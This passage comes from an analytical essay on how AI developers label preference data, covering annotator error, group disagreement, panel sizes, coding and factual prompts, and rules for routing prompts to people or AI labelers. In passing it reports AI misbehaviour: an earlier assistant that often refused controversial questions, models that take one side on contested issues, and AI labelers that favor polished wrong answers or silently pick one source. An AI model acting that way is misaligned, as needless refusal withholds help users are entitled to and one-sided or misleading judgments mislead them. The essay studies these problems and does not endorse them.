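A statistical model can also help separate errors from group differences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents one in which each group has its own correct label for each item. An annotator either gives her group's label or answers carelessly, and the model estimates the groups' labels and each person's reliability. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, estimated reliability correlated at 0.81 with true reliability. The correlation was only 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone, because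 it counts systematic dissent as poor work.

On real data, the method improved predictions of how groups would rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think the groups didn't differ systematically on offensiveness, although individuals did. Some people rated an encouraging message as offensive because it contained a swear word. This shows a weakness in the method's central assumption, because the model treats outnumbered members of a group as careless even when their disagreement is sincere.

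Annotators can sometimes identify their own errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the labels and explanations made sense. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects it. A developer could do the same with the discipline pair by asking parents to explain their labels and, a week later, to judge whether the labels and explanations still make sense. This takes more time than a filter, so it is most practical for prompts where a few people dissent and the developer can't tell why.

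### Testing whether groups differ

After removing careless annotations, the developer can test whether the remaining disagreement depends on which group annotators belong to. GRASP, for instance, divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the group has no common view on the task.

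Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to the 104 remaining DICES raters. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if he or she answered "unsafe" to any of the safety questions. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. The agreement figures in the table are corrected for chance.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
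|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other partly because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, while raters overall did so less than twice as often. All five ratios were significant when tested separately, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for testing many groups, which produces some significant results by chance. The group also had only nine men, a small sample for drawing conclusions about White American men in general.

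The results depend on how researchers measure agreement. When Aroyo and colleagues compared ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with each other most by the measure used in the table, but White raters agreed most by two other measures. One of these was the average share of a group's members who chose the group's most popular answer. A developer should choose a measure before looking at the results, or at least report several.

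A developer also can't assume that the groups that differ on one task will differ on another. In six of D3's eight regions, raters agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders, and three of these results remained significant after the correction. The highest ratio, 2.2, was for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries, although age hadn't mattered in DICES.

GRASP gives each group one ratio for a whole dataset, so it can't mark individual prompts as contested. It is mainly useful for deciding whom to recruit. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a large, varied panel, finding out which characteristics matter, and then choosing smaller panels that vary in those characteristics. The developer still needs a measure for each prompt, such as the variance between groups, to label individual prompts and train a classifier on them.

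### How many annotators a prompt needs

With a small panel, a developer can easily miss a sizable minority. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A and 20% would prefer response B. The chance that n randomly chosen annotators all prefer A, making the prompt look unanimous, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% with three annotators, 11% with 10 and 0.4% with 25.

A single dissenting vote may be a slip, so it isn't enough to show that a prompt is contested. If 5% of labels are slips, a panel of 25 will produce at least one dissenting vote on 72% of the prompts on which everyone agrees. The developer therefore has to require more dissenting votes from larger panels. The table compares three possible rules.

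| Panel size | Dissenting votes required | Prompts flagged when 20% of votes dissent | Prompts flagged when 5% of votes are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 2 | 62% | 9% |
| 25 | 3 | 90% | 13% |

Using 25 annotators instead of three nearly doubles the share of contested prompts the developer finds, while the share of false alarms stays about the same. The rules still don't depend on who dissented.

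Most datasets have far too few annotators per item for this. Aroyo and colleagues put the usual number at three to five. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for comparing AI judges with human annotators, uses three in its main experiments. The next table shows the probability that an item receives no dissenting vote in each of four datasets, assuming that annotators are chosen at random and make no slips. The Kumar dataset contains comments rated for toxicity.

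| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | No dissent seen if 20% would dissent | No dissent seen if 5% would dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 | 41% | 81% |
| Kumar | about 106,000 | 5 | 33% | 77% |
| D3 | 4,554 | 24 | 0.5% | 29% |
| DICES | 350 | 104 | almost never | 0.5% |

Having many annotators overall doesn't solve the problem. More than 17,000 people contributed to the Kumar dataset, but each comment got only about five votes, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many comments on which no grouping of the annotators could account for all the polarization. At the other extreme, Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which 641 people labeled 15 posts.

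Recommended panel sizes differ because they serve different purposes. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 people for a yes-or-no question, so that a clear majority can be statistically significant. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates of how polarization relates to groups improve little beyond 20 annotators per item, though the evidence comes mainly from DICES. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that telling two similar models apart by one common measure of error required at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items.

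Random panels need more labels to capture the views of small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 10 will contain none of its members 35% of the time. In one of Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to identify a group's view with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just enlarging the panel.

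Comparing groups on a single prompt can take even more people. If 95% of one group and 20% of another prefer A, a few members of each are usually enough to show the difference. But if the shares are 80% and 60%, the developer needs about 80 people from each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Even DICES is too small for that, since its largest ethnic group has 25 raters. On most prompts, a developer can detect only large differences between groups.

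### Cost, privacy and crude categories

*Who and What?* (2026) supports perspectivism but concedes that collecting many labels per item can be a problem for groups with little funding. However, a developer who uses the labels to build a classifier needs a large panel only for a sample of the prompts. At a dollar per label, having 25 people label 500 prompts costs $12,500, while having four people label all 10,000 costs $40,000. The developer can also reuse the labeled sample for later batches, as long as the kinds of prompts and responses don't change much.

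The developer can save more by choosing which annotator labels which item. In *ACTOR* (2023), a model that made these choices itself performed about as well as one trained on all the data, while using around 30% of the annotation budget. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) finds that such selection saves most when there are many annotators, and warns that searching for every view can give too much weight to very small minorities or to noise. All these savings depend on how well a classifier trained on the sample works on new prompts, and predictors trained on such labels have so far been weak.

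Recording who gave each label creates a privacy risk. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation, warns that published demographic details can make annotators identifiable. In DICES, only two of the 104 raters were White millennials. Someone who knew that a particular White millennial had taken part could narrow her 350 safety judgments down to one of two sets. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the individual records private and publishing only totals for groups above a minimum size.

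Less sensitive questions may partly replace demographic ones. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that annotators' answers to a survey about their online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, and less invasive than extensive demographic questions. But a developer still needs demographic data to find out whether, say, religious parents are losing out.

Demographic categories are also crude. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding annotators' demographic traits to a model didn't significantly improve its predictions of their individual labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But a trait that barely helps predict individual labels can still matter for choosing a panel. If 60% of parents and 45% of non-parents prefer response A, knowing whether someone has children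 barely helps predict their choice, but a panel of parents would usually choose A and a panel of non-parents would usually choose B.

Developers can also avoid fixed categories by grouping annotators by how they vote or how they answer questions about values. If they keep the individual labels, they can try new groupings later without collecting the votes again. For example, if votes on the two sorting functions don't differ by age or ethnicity, developers can divide the same votes by programming experience, provided the annotators were asked about it.

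## Whether coding and factual prompts hide group-dependent preferences

If two sorting functions both return the right list on every test, the developer still has to find out which one is better. Correctness can be objective for a prompt even when the choice between two correct responses is contested. If a classifier marks the sorting prompt as objective because tests exist, the AI labeler will choose between functions that the tests can't distinguish.

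Tests also identify a better response in fewer pairs as models improve. If each response has an independent 60% chance of being correct, exactly one is correct in 48% of pairs. At 95%, exactly one is correct in fewer than 10% of pairs, and both are correct in 90%.

### What tests can settle

Tests are good evidence of correctness, but they sometimes pass incorrect code or fail correct code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined a benchmark that uses software projects' own tests to decide whether an AI model has fixed a real problem. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who wrote each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human code. Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style,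 but others failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes the opposite error, in which a test written for one specific change rejects other working solutions. This error was less common in METR's sample, where maintainers found it on 1 of 27 problems.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they judged them 90% of the way to acceptable. They apparently thought most of the fixes were nearly good enough and disagreed with earlier reviewers about the remaining details. They worked without their usual automated tools, which may explain some of the rejections.

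FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, separates essential requirements from finer points of quality. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every requirement that a maintainer would treat as blocking in a code review. Passing solutions then receive a weighted quality score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists clean style and project conventions among the criteria, which maintainers write. These criteria work like a written labeling policy because they determine which solution suits the project, regardless of what other programmers would prefer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a sorting function usually supplies no such policy.

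Programmers agree on some aspects of quality without one. For *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), ten experienced developers reviewed AI-written code with and without "code smells" (recognized signs of poor design). They accepted 83.3% of the clean code as it was and marked 76.7% of the code with smells for rewriting. The researchers had explained each smell beforehand, which probably increased agreement. Still, an AI labeler could reasonably label a pair in which only one solution has such a flaw.

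### How experts rate two working solutions

Programmers agree much less about comments, structure and efficiency. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions to the same problems. Both solutions in a pair were supposed to work, but they differed on one of four axes. For commenting and modularity, the team had a language model write the opposite version of existing code, then checked the result by hand. People wrote both solutions in the other pairs.

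The 73 raters had computer science degrees and backgrounds in software engineering. Each had passed a test with questions such as which of two code snippets had more comments. Three raters scored each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first solution) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

| Axis | What differs | Share of pairs | Mean gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
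| Commenting | Few or many explanatory comments | 26% | 1.93 |
| Modularity | One block of code or several small functions | 24% | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How fast running time and memory use grow with the input | 35% | 1.67 |
| Readability | How easy the code is to follow | 15% | 1.49 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 1.74 |

If two people each picked one of the six ratings at random, their ratings would differ by 35/18, or 1.94, on average. Two experts' ratings on commenting differed by about that much. One pair of code samples showed two versions of a Fibonacci function, one with few comments and one with a comment at nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version (5), and the other two clearly preferred the one with few comments (1 and 1).

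The experts could have produced a gap of this size without answering at random. Two equally large camps, one always choosing 0 or 1 and the other 4 or 5, would have an average gap of 2.25. Indifference can't explain the gap, since people who didn't care could choose 2 or 3, and their ratings would differ by only 0.5 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same pairs, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts' overall and 0.32 on the readability pairs. No model could predict random ratings that well, so the experts' ratings weren't random.

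Ordinary response pairs would probably divide people less. Mokhova and colleagues chose solutions that differed clearly on one axis and told the experts what the difference was, whereas two responses that a developer samples from the same model may have almost the same number of comments. The result shows that people can disagree about coding prompts, but not how often they would in a normal batch of preference data. The Community Alignment survey has the same limitation for everyday prompts.

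Some of the disagreement also comes from ambiguity. One pair compares two sorting algorithms, a bubble sort and a merge sort. Two experts preferred the bubble sort, while the third slightly preferred the merge sort because it is more efficient on larger lists. On a list of ten items, the difference in speed hardly matters, so the simpler bubble sort may be better. The problem didn't say how long the lists would be, and a user could resolve the ambiguity by adding that.

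Careless rating can also look like a difference in taste. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of readability ratings for Java code. In one set, 120 people, mostly computer science students, rated the same 100 snippets from 1 to 5, and some snippets got both a 1 and a 5. The team compared each person's ratings across snippets and found that about 32% of the ratings in this set, and 23% in the other, might contradict others by the same person. They judged contradictions by reading the code, so they may have missed a rater's reasons. Even so, a developer who treated all disagreement about readability as a conflict between groups would mistake a lot of noise for group differences.

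### How AI labelers rate the same solutions

Mokhova and colleagues first tested whether 13 language models made the same choice in words and in code. Each model chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between two code solutions that matched those descriptions. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the solution that matched the description they had chosen 25–35% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choices. Some smaller models matched more often only because they nearly always picked the option in the same position. When the team swapped the order of the options, Qwen3-8B never kept its original choice.

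Five models then rated every pair on the experts' scale. Most chose mainly the ends of the scale, while the experts' ratings were more evenly spread. An AI labeler that did this would record a strong preference even when experts were mildly divided on a pair, and the reward model would learn a large difference in score between the two responses.

GPT-5 mini, which Mokhova and colleagues label "GPT-5", was the exception. Its overall distribution of ratings was the closest to the experts', differing by 0.12 on a measure where 0 means identical, against 0.28 to 0.72 for the other four models. But on individual pairs, its ratings were on average 1.85 points from the mean of the three experts' ratings, the second-largest distance of the five models. A developer who compared only the overall distributions would conclude that GPT-5 mini could stand in for the experts, even though its ratings often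 favored a different solution.

The model's 1.85 and the experts' 1.74 measure different things. For people, the team averaged the gap between two individuals, while for a model, they took its distance from the mean of three people. Averaging pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, which makes the model's figure smaller. If three experts and a model all chose at random, the gap between two experts would average 1.94, but the model's distance from the experts' mean would average only about 1.65. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5 mini agrees with experts nearly as well as they agree with each other.

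The researchers collected no demographic information about the raters, so the study can't show whether any of these preferences depend on group, such as whether people with two years of experience want more comments than people with twenty.

### Factual prompts that people can disagree about

Factual prompts also range from settled to contested. The boiling point of water at 3,000 meters is settled, so an accurate AI labeler can choose between two responses when only one is correct.

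On other questions, the sources conflict. For instance, estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic run from about 17 million to 100 million. One response might give a middle figure of 50 million, while another gives the range and explains why historians disagree. A reader curious about the number and a student writing an essay might well prefer different responses.

A model may also settle on one source without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small language model questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers, and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 cases and left the question open in 22.4%. In one case, the documents gave 1996 and 1989 as the release year of the first Pokémon game, and the model answered 1989 without noting the disagreement. Larger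 models would presumably do better, and the study did not measure which answers people prefer. But an AI labeler that did the same could mark a response as wrong because it relied on the other source.

In a dispute, people disagree about the answer even when they know the same facts. Suppose a user asks which country the Falkland Islands belong to. One response is "the United Kingdom", and another is "the United Kingdom governs the islands, but Argentina claims them". Both are correct about who governs the islands, but British and Argentine readers would probably differ on which response is better.

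Models often take one side of a dispute consistently. In Triedman and Shmatikov's *MILLSTONE* (2025), nine language models had to choose a side on contentious American issues, such as whether schools should ban certain books and whether golf is a sport. The benchmark has 107 issues, but some models answered questions on only a few. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the model's answers favored the same side. On 21 issues, every model tested on the full benchmark was that one-sided.

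These issues aren't territorial claims, and taking a side is a different task from judging someone else's response. But the results suggest that an AI labeler could give nearly unanimous labels on questions that divide the public. Its labels might also depend on what it has just read, because authoritative arguments for one side often changed the models' answers.

People who agree on a fact may still disagree about how to present it, including how long the answer should be, how cautiously to word it, and how much to assume the reader knows. Among the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the most common disagreement was over the amount of detail.

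Some of these differences may depend on who is reading. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), a study of AI-written analogies in computing courses, cites an experiment in which elementary school teachers and sixth-grade students compared explanations of programming concepts. Both groups cared about clarity, relatability and how well an explanation taught the concept, but they preferred different explanations. Teachers liked AI-written explanations for simple concepts and human-written ones for harder concepts such as loops. A developer who hired teachers to label explanations for children could therefore end up with an assistant that suits teachers better than children.

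A classifier can often recognize a dispute from its topic, and it might learn which questions have conflicting sources. Group differences over presentation are harder to detect because almost any factual prompt allows a short answer and a long one. If that made a prompt contested, hardly any prompts would be left for the AI labeler. The developer needs to know which presentation choices divide groups.

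### Evidence that groups prefer different models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, the largest study of such differences, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities. The researchers recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and estimated a ranking of the models for each group.

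They then measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political groups. If group rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift among 28 models would be about 9.3 places. Age groups therefore largely agreed on which models were good, with some clear exceptions. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

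Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move a model several places. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so this would affect all three characteristics about equally and doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the others.

Petrova and colleagues don't break down the age differences by task. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and 2.4% as technical assistance. The age differences probably didn't come only from conversations outside information seeking, because they would have to be about 3.5 times as large there to produce the same overall effect. But people seeking information can ask about disputed questions as well as settled facts, and health was the most common subject. Only about 575 conversations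 were technical assistance, too few to rank 28 models separately for three age groups.

The rankings also mix correctness with preference. If one model makes more mistakes and older people notice them less often, the age groups will rank it differently even if they want the same thing. Participants aged 55 and over called a tie on task performance 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those aged 18 to 34, while the age groups called ties on communication style about equally often. Older participants may have found it harder to judge which model had done the task better, although they may also have cared less about the differences.

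All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers conclude that they need feedback from many kinds of people. The team released its data, so others can check the findings and could compare the age groups on information-seeking conversations alone.

Votes also differ by group on LMArena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided these votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups favored different models 42–47% of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect competence, since a model that writes poor Polish will lose votes from Polish speakers whatever their values. The researchers also didn't separate the votes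 by task.

Smaller studies have too few participants to rule out group differences. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) had 57 people choose between original responses and versions revised to reduce risks. Location, language and experience had no statistically significant effect on their overall preference. Yet speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the revised versions, so the study could have missed a large difference.

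### Evidence about groups of programmers

The studies of programmers are less clear. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers try to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then showed them an AI-written solution, with comments for some and without for others. They measured how closely each participant's final code resembled the AI's. Whatever the participants' expertise, comments affected how much of the solution they adopted, although the researchers had expected comments to matter less to people with more expertise.

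This is evidence against the assumption that beginners want comments and experts don't. It isn't conclusive, because no participant chose between two versions of the same code. An expert might copy a commented solution and still prefer one without comments. Detecting that an effect differs between groups also takes many more participants than detecting the effect itself.

Another study suggests that developers' backgrounds affect how much they agree about code readability. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found moderate to good agreement among Java developers with similar backgrounds. In an earlier study by the same team, developers with different amounts of experience and from very different companies agreed less. The researchers think shared conventions may explain the difference, but they also changed how they collected the data, and missing ratings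 may have affected their earlier measure of agreement.

Blind programmers have different needs from sighted ones. *HACI* (2025), a study of a coding interface for visually impaired students, explains that they use screen readers, which present code one line at a time. Looking something up elsewhere in a file is slow, and programming languages that use words instead of symbols are easier to follow. A sighted programmer may like a compact line full of brackets that is tiring to hear read aloud. A random panel of ten programmers would rarely include anyone who is blind, so a developer would have to recruit blind programmers deliberately to learn what they prefer.

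### What would show a group difference in coding

Published evidence shows that individual programmers disagree about working code and that age groups rank chatbots differently, but neither finding shows that groups of programmers prefer different solutions. The average gap of 1.74 between two experts could arise if beginners and professionals favored opposite solutions, but also if both groups were split in the same way.

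A study could settle this by having beginners and professionals compare the same pairs of solutions, all of which had already passed tests. Some pairs should differ clearly in commenting or structure, to find out which differences can make the groups disagree. Others should come straight from the developer's current model, to find out how often the groups disagree in practice. Participants should judge some pairs again a week later, so researchers can separate stable preferences from careless answers.

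About 80 people from each group would be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%. If each person labeled 20 pairs, the study would need 3,200 labels and cost at least $3,200. The researchers could also combine votes from different pairs, as long as they recorded each vote as "more comments" or "fewer comments" instead of "A" or "B".

Researchers could test factual prompts the same way by asking people with and without a science education to compare short and detailed answers about boiling water. If both groups preferred the detailed answer equally often, the developer could leave the choice to an AI labeler without disadvantaging either group.

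### Whether personalization would work better

One objection is that even a clear group difference wouldn't justify a panel. Comments, length and layout are matters of style that an assistant can adapt to each user. A programmer can simply ask for code without comments, whereas a panel's labels would train the assistant towards whatever most of the panel preferred. *Show and Tell* (2025), a study of how to control the style of AI-written code through prompts, reviews evidence that solutions can pass the same tests and still differ measurably in naming, length and documentation. An assistant could therefore change the style of its code without making it less correct.

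A survey by Mokhova and colleagues partly supports this. Before building their dataset, they surveyed 25 programmers, who said that project or company requirements influenced their choices on all four axes. The same person may want many comments in a shared codebase and none in a one-off script. A panel can't know which situation a user is in, but the user can tell the assistant, or the assistant can look at the project's existing code.

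Personalization is harder when users don't state their preferences. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few of a developer's readability ratings and had it predict the rest. GPT-4o did worse than a general model that ignored who was rating. Contradictory ratings may partly explain this result, but an assistant would have to learn from similarly inconsistent feedback.

Guessing from demographic traits has its own risks. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models the nationality, gender and experience of the person they were helping. The models often mentioned these details or added culturally specific greetings, but the style of the code hardly changed. Correctness did change, although it shouldn't depend on the user. Compared with giving no user description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by an average of 1.54 percentage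 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose.

The type of cue that reveals a user's identity to a model can affect its responses more than the identity itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as names and explicit descriptions. When the type of cue was the same, the effects on responses to Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.66 when the group was the same but the type of cue differed.

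The case for personalization is therefore strongest when people know what they want and can say it. A professional who dislikes comments can turn them off. But a student who has never written a sorting function may not know that a version with comments exists, and a blind programmer shouldn't have to explain to every new assistant how a screen reader works. Both will get the assistant's default style, which reflects an AI labeler's preferences if one supplied the preference labels.

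## From classification to label source: the rules in use

A prompt's tag has no effect until the developer has a rule for choosing a label source based on it. Most published pipelines don't send contested prompts to human labelers, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* sends them the objective prompts first.

### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | How it works | What happens to the discipline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no gate | Contested prompts go to people, all others to an AI labeler | A panel labels it if the classifier marks it as contested |
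| Threshold | Prompts that score above a cutoff go to people | A panel labels it if its score is high enough |
| Several destinations | Each pair goes to an automatic check, an AI labeler or a panel | A panel labels it, since no check can settle it |
| Discard | The developer drops pairs without a clear winner | Nobody labels it |

A topic list usually works as a gate. It is easy to apply, but the developer can't adjust how many prompts go to people without changing the list.

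A threshold lets the developer weigh costs. Suppose a panel costs $4 per prompt and an AI label one cent, and the developer would pay $20 to keep an AI labeler from deciding a contested prompt. If q is the chance that the prompt is contested, the panel is worth its price when q × $20 is more than $3.99, or when q is above about 20%. This calculation works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. A detector can have a high AUROC even if all its scores are far too low, because AUROC depends only on how it ranks the prompts. The developer therefore has to compare the scores with the share of contested prompts in a labeled sample before choosing a cutoff.

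When a rule chooses among several label sources, the order of the checks matters. For the sorting function, the developer runs the tests first. If both candidates pass and a written policy, such as a company's style guide, settles the choice, an AI labeler can make it. Otherwise the pair goes to a panel, at least if groups of programmers are likely to differ. The developer has to generate the responses before applying this rule, because it sorts pairs of responses instead of prompts.

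Discarding contested pairs saves money but doesn't make the assistant neutral. A reward model trained without any pairs about disciplining children will still score the assistant's answers on the subject, based on what it learned from other prompts, such as a preference for longer or more cautious answers.

### Thresholds that look for AI mistakes

Some pipelines use a threshold to find pairs that an AI has probably labeled wrongly. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have a language model label every pair and train a reward model on the labels. They rank the pairs by how far the labeled winner's score exceeds the loser's. A large positive gap means the label fits the overall pattern, so they keep it. People label pairs with small or moderately negative gaps. When the gap is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without human review. After several rounds, the labels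 were about as accurate as those in a fully human-labeled dataset, with 6–7% of the human work.

This method finds pairs that the AI labeler judged inconsistently, which are not necessarily the pairs people disagree about. Suppose an AI labeler favors penalties in nearly all of 1,000 pairs about disciplining children. The reward model will learn this pattern, the gaps will be large, and the method will treat the labels as correct. A person would see such a pair only by chance, in a check that covers less than 0.1% of the data. If the labeler had favored the other side in 20 of the pairs, the method would probably send those 20 to people or reverse their labels.

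*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating contested pairs from difficult ones. Its method distinguishes a reward model's uncertainty about pairs unlike its training data from its uncertainty about familiar kinds of pairs on which people's preferences are divided. It sends only the unfamiliar pairs to a stronger, slower language model. The team reasons that disagreement inherent in human preferences can't be reduced, so a stronger judge may not help with it.

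By that reasoning, the reward model could predict a 70:30 split on the discipline pair and treat it as familiar if the training data contained many similar pairs with split votes. But the method cannot send pairs to people, so the reward model would still judge this one. The system runs during reinforcement learning, when even a slow language model delays training, so waiting for a panel would hardly be practical. A developer could still set aside the familiar, evenly divided pairs for people to label later.

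### Two earlier ways of dividing the work

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had people label helpfulness and a language model label harmlessness. The source of a prompt determined who labeled it. For prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the language model chose the response that better fitted a principle from a written list of about ten. The team then trained one reward model on both sets of labels.

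They divided the work this way to show that the technique worked, not because they thought harmlessness was objective, and they note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities. They were also dissatisfied with their earlier human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

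A developer who sorts by contestedness would question this division, because disputes over safety and whether to comply are among the clearest conflicts of value in preference data. But the AI labeler was applying a policy, so people could influence its labels by helping to write the principles. Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make training easier to inspect, since nobody can read and summarize tens of thousands of labels. They admit they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and say a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. In the experiment, a few researchers therefore made the value judgments that crowdworkers had made before, and the AI labeler made the rest where the principles were open to interpretation.

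*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from Tencent, used an AI labeler for every prompt but varied its instructions by category. At first, GPT-3.5 compared all responses the same way, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions it tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

For these two categories, the team then had the model check each final answer against a known solution. A correct response beat an incorrect one, and it compared the reasoning only when both were correct. If both were wrong, the team recorded no preference, effectively discarding the pair. The table shows how often the AI labels matched those of human evaluators, excluding ties.

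| Category | Same procedure for all | Procedure by category |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% |

The change raised the cost of labeling all nine responses to a prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, whereas having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3.

The team also asked people to judge the trained models on 240 prompts. After training on the original AI labels, the model won more comparisons, but the share of satisfactory responses fell by 4.58 percentage points. With the new procedure, that share rose by 2.08 points. These changes amount to only 11 and 5 prompts, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the team's explanation that the original labels improved the style of the answers but made them less correct.

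The original procedure still applied to open questions, so GPT-3.5 would have labeled the discipline prompt. Its labels matched the evaluators' 78% of the time in this category, but that doesn't show whether different evaluators would have made the same choices.

### What Skywork-Reward-V2 does with its tags

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a dataset built from 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, language models tagged about a million of these pairs by task category, objectivity and level of controversy. For each pair, the models also listed the qualities a good response should have and wrote a specific judging guideline.

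| Tag | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Objective | 74.8% |
| Low controversy | 73.8% |
| Medium controversy | 20.0% |
| High controversy | 6.2% |

The objective pairs and the low-controversy pairs aren't necessarily the same. Based on these shares alone, anywhere from 49% to 74% of all pairs could have both tags. The shares also reflect the sources of the data. Information seeking, coding and mathematics make up about 81% of the pairs, and more than 95% of the pairs are in English.

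People checked the tags on 500 random items and judged 87.4% of the objectivity tags and 90.6% of the controversy tags correct. If the shares above are accurate, tagging every pair as objective would be right about three quarters of the time, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. People may also have accepted tags more readily because they saw them before judging. The check doesn't show how many of the wrong tags marked a subjective pair as objective, which is the error that matters most for routing.

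The team used the tags to decide which pairs people should verify first, giving priority to those that were objective and low in controversy. This is roughly the reverse of giving contested pairs to people. If an annotator couldn't decide which response was better, the team discarded the pair rather than sending it to an AI labeler.

One reason was that many pairs had no clear winner. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses were requests for clarification that differed only in wording. Another reason was speed, because language models could check the responses in batches of objective pairs before an annotator read them. Early experiments also suggested that reward models trained on opposing preferences tend to learn superficial features, such as text format, though the team says it did not study this enough.

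These reasons make sense given the team's aim and its small staff. The team wanted reward models that did well on seven benchmarks, and it notes that the test pairs it reviewed had clear winners. Its fewer than 20 annotators, who included some of the researchers, spent 10 seconds to five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Their time was better spent on clear pairs, which gave the AI labelers reliable examples to follow, than on contested pairs, where each label would have recorded the opinions of one or two people.

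But the discard rule treats trivial differences and conflicts of value alike. If both responses ask for clarification, hardly anyone will care which one wins. An annotator may also be unable to decide between an evening without television and a talk about what happened, although many parents would care a great deal. The team later concluded that it might have been better to have language models describe how the two responses differ and to choose pairs for annotation based on those descriptions, but it lacked the resources to do this for millions of pairs. Such descriptions could help a developer tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

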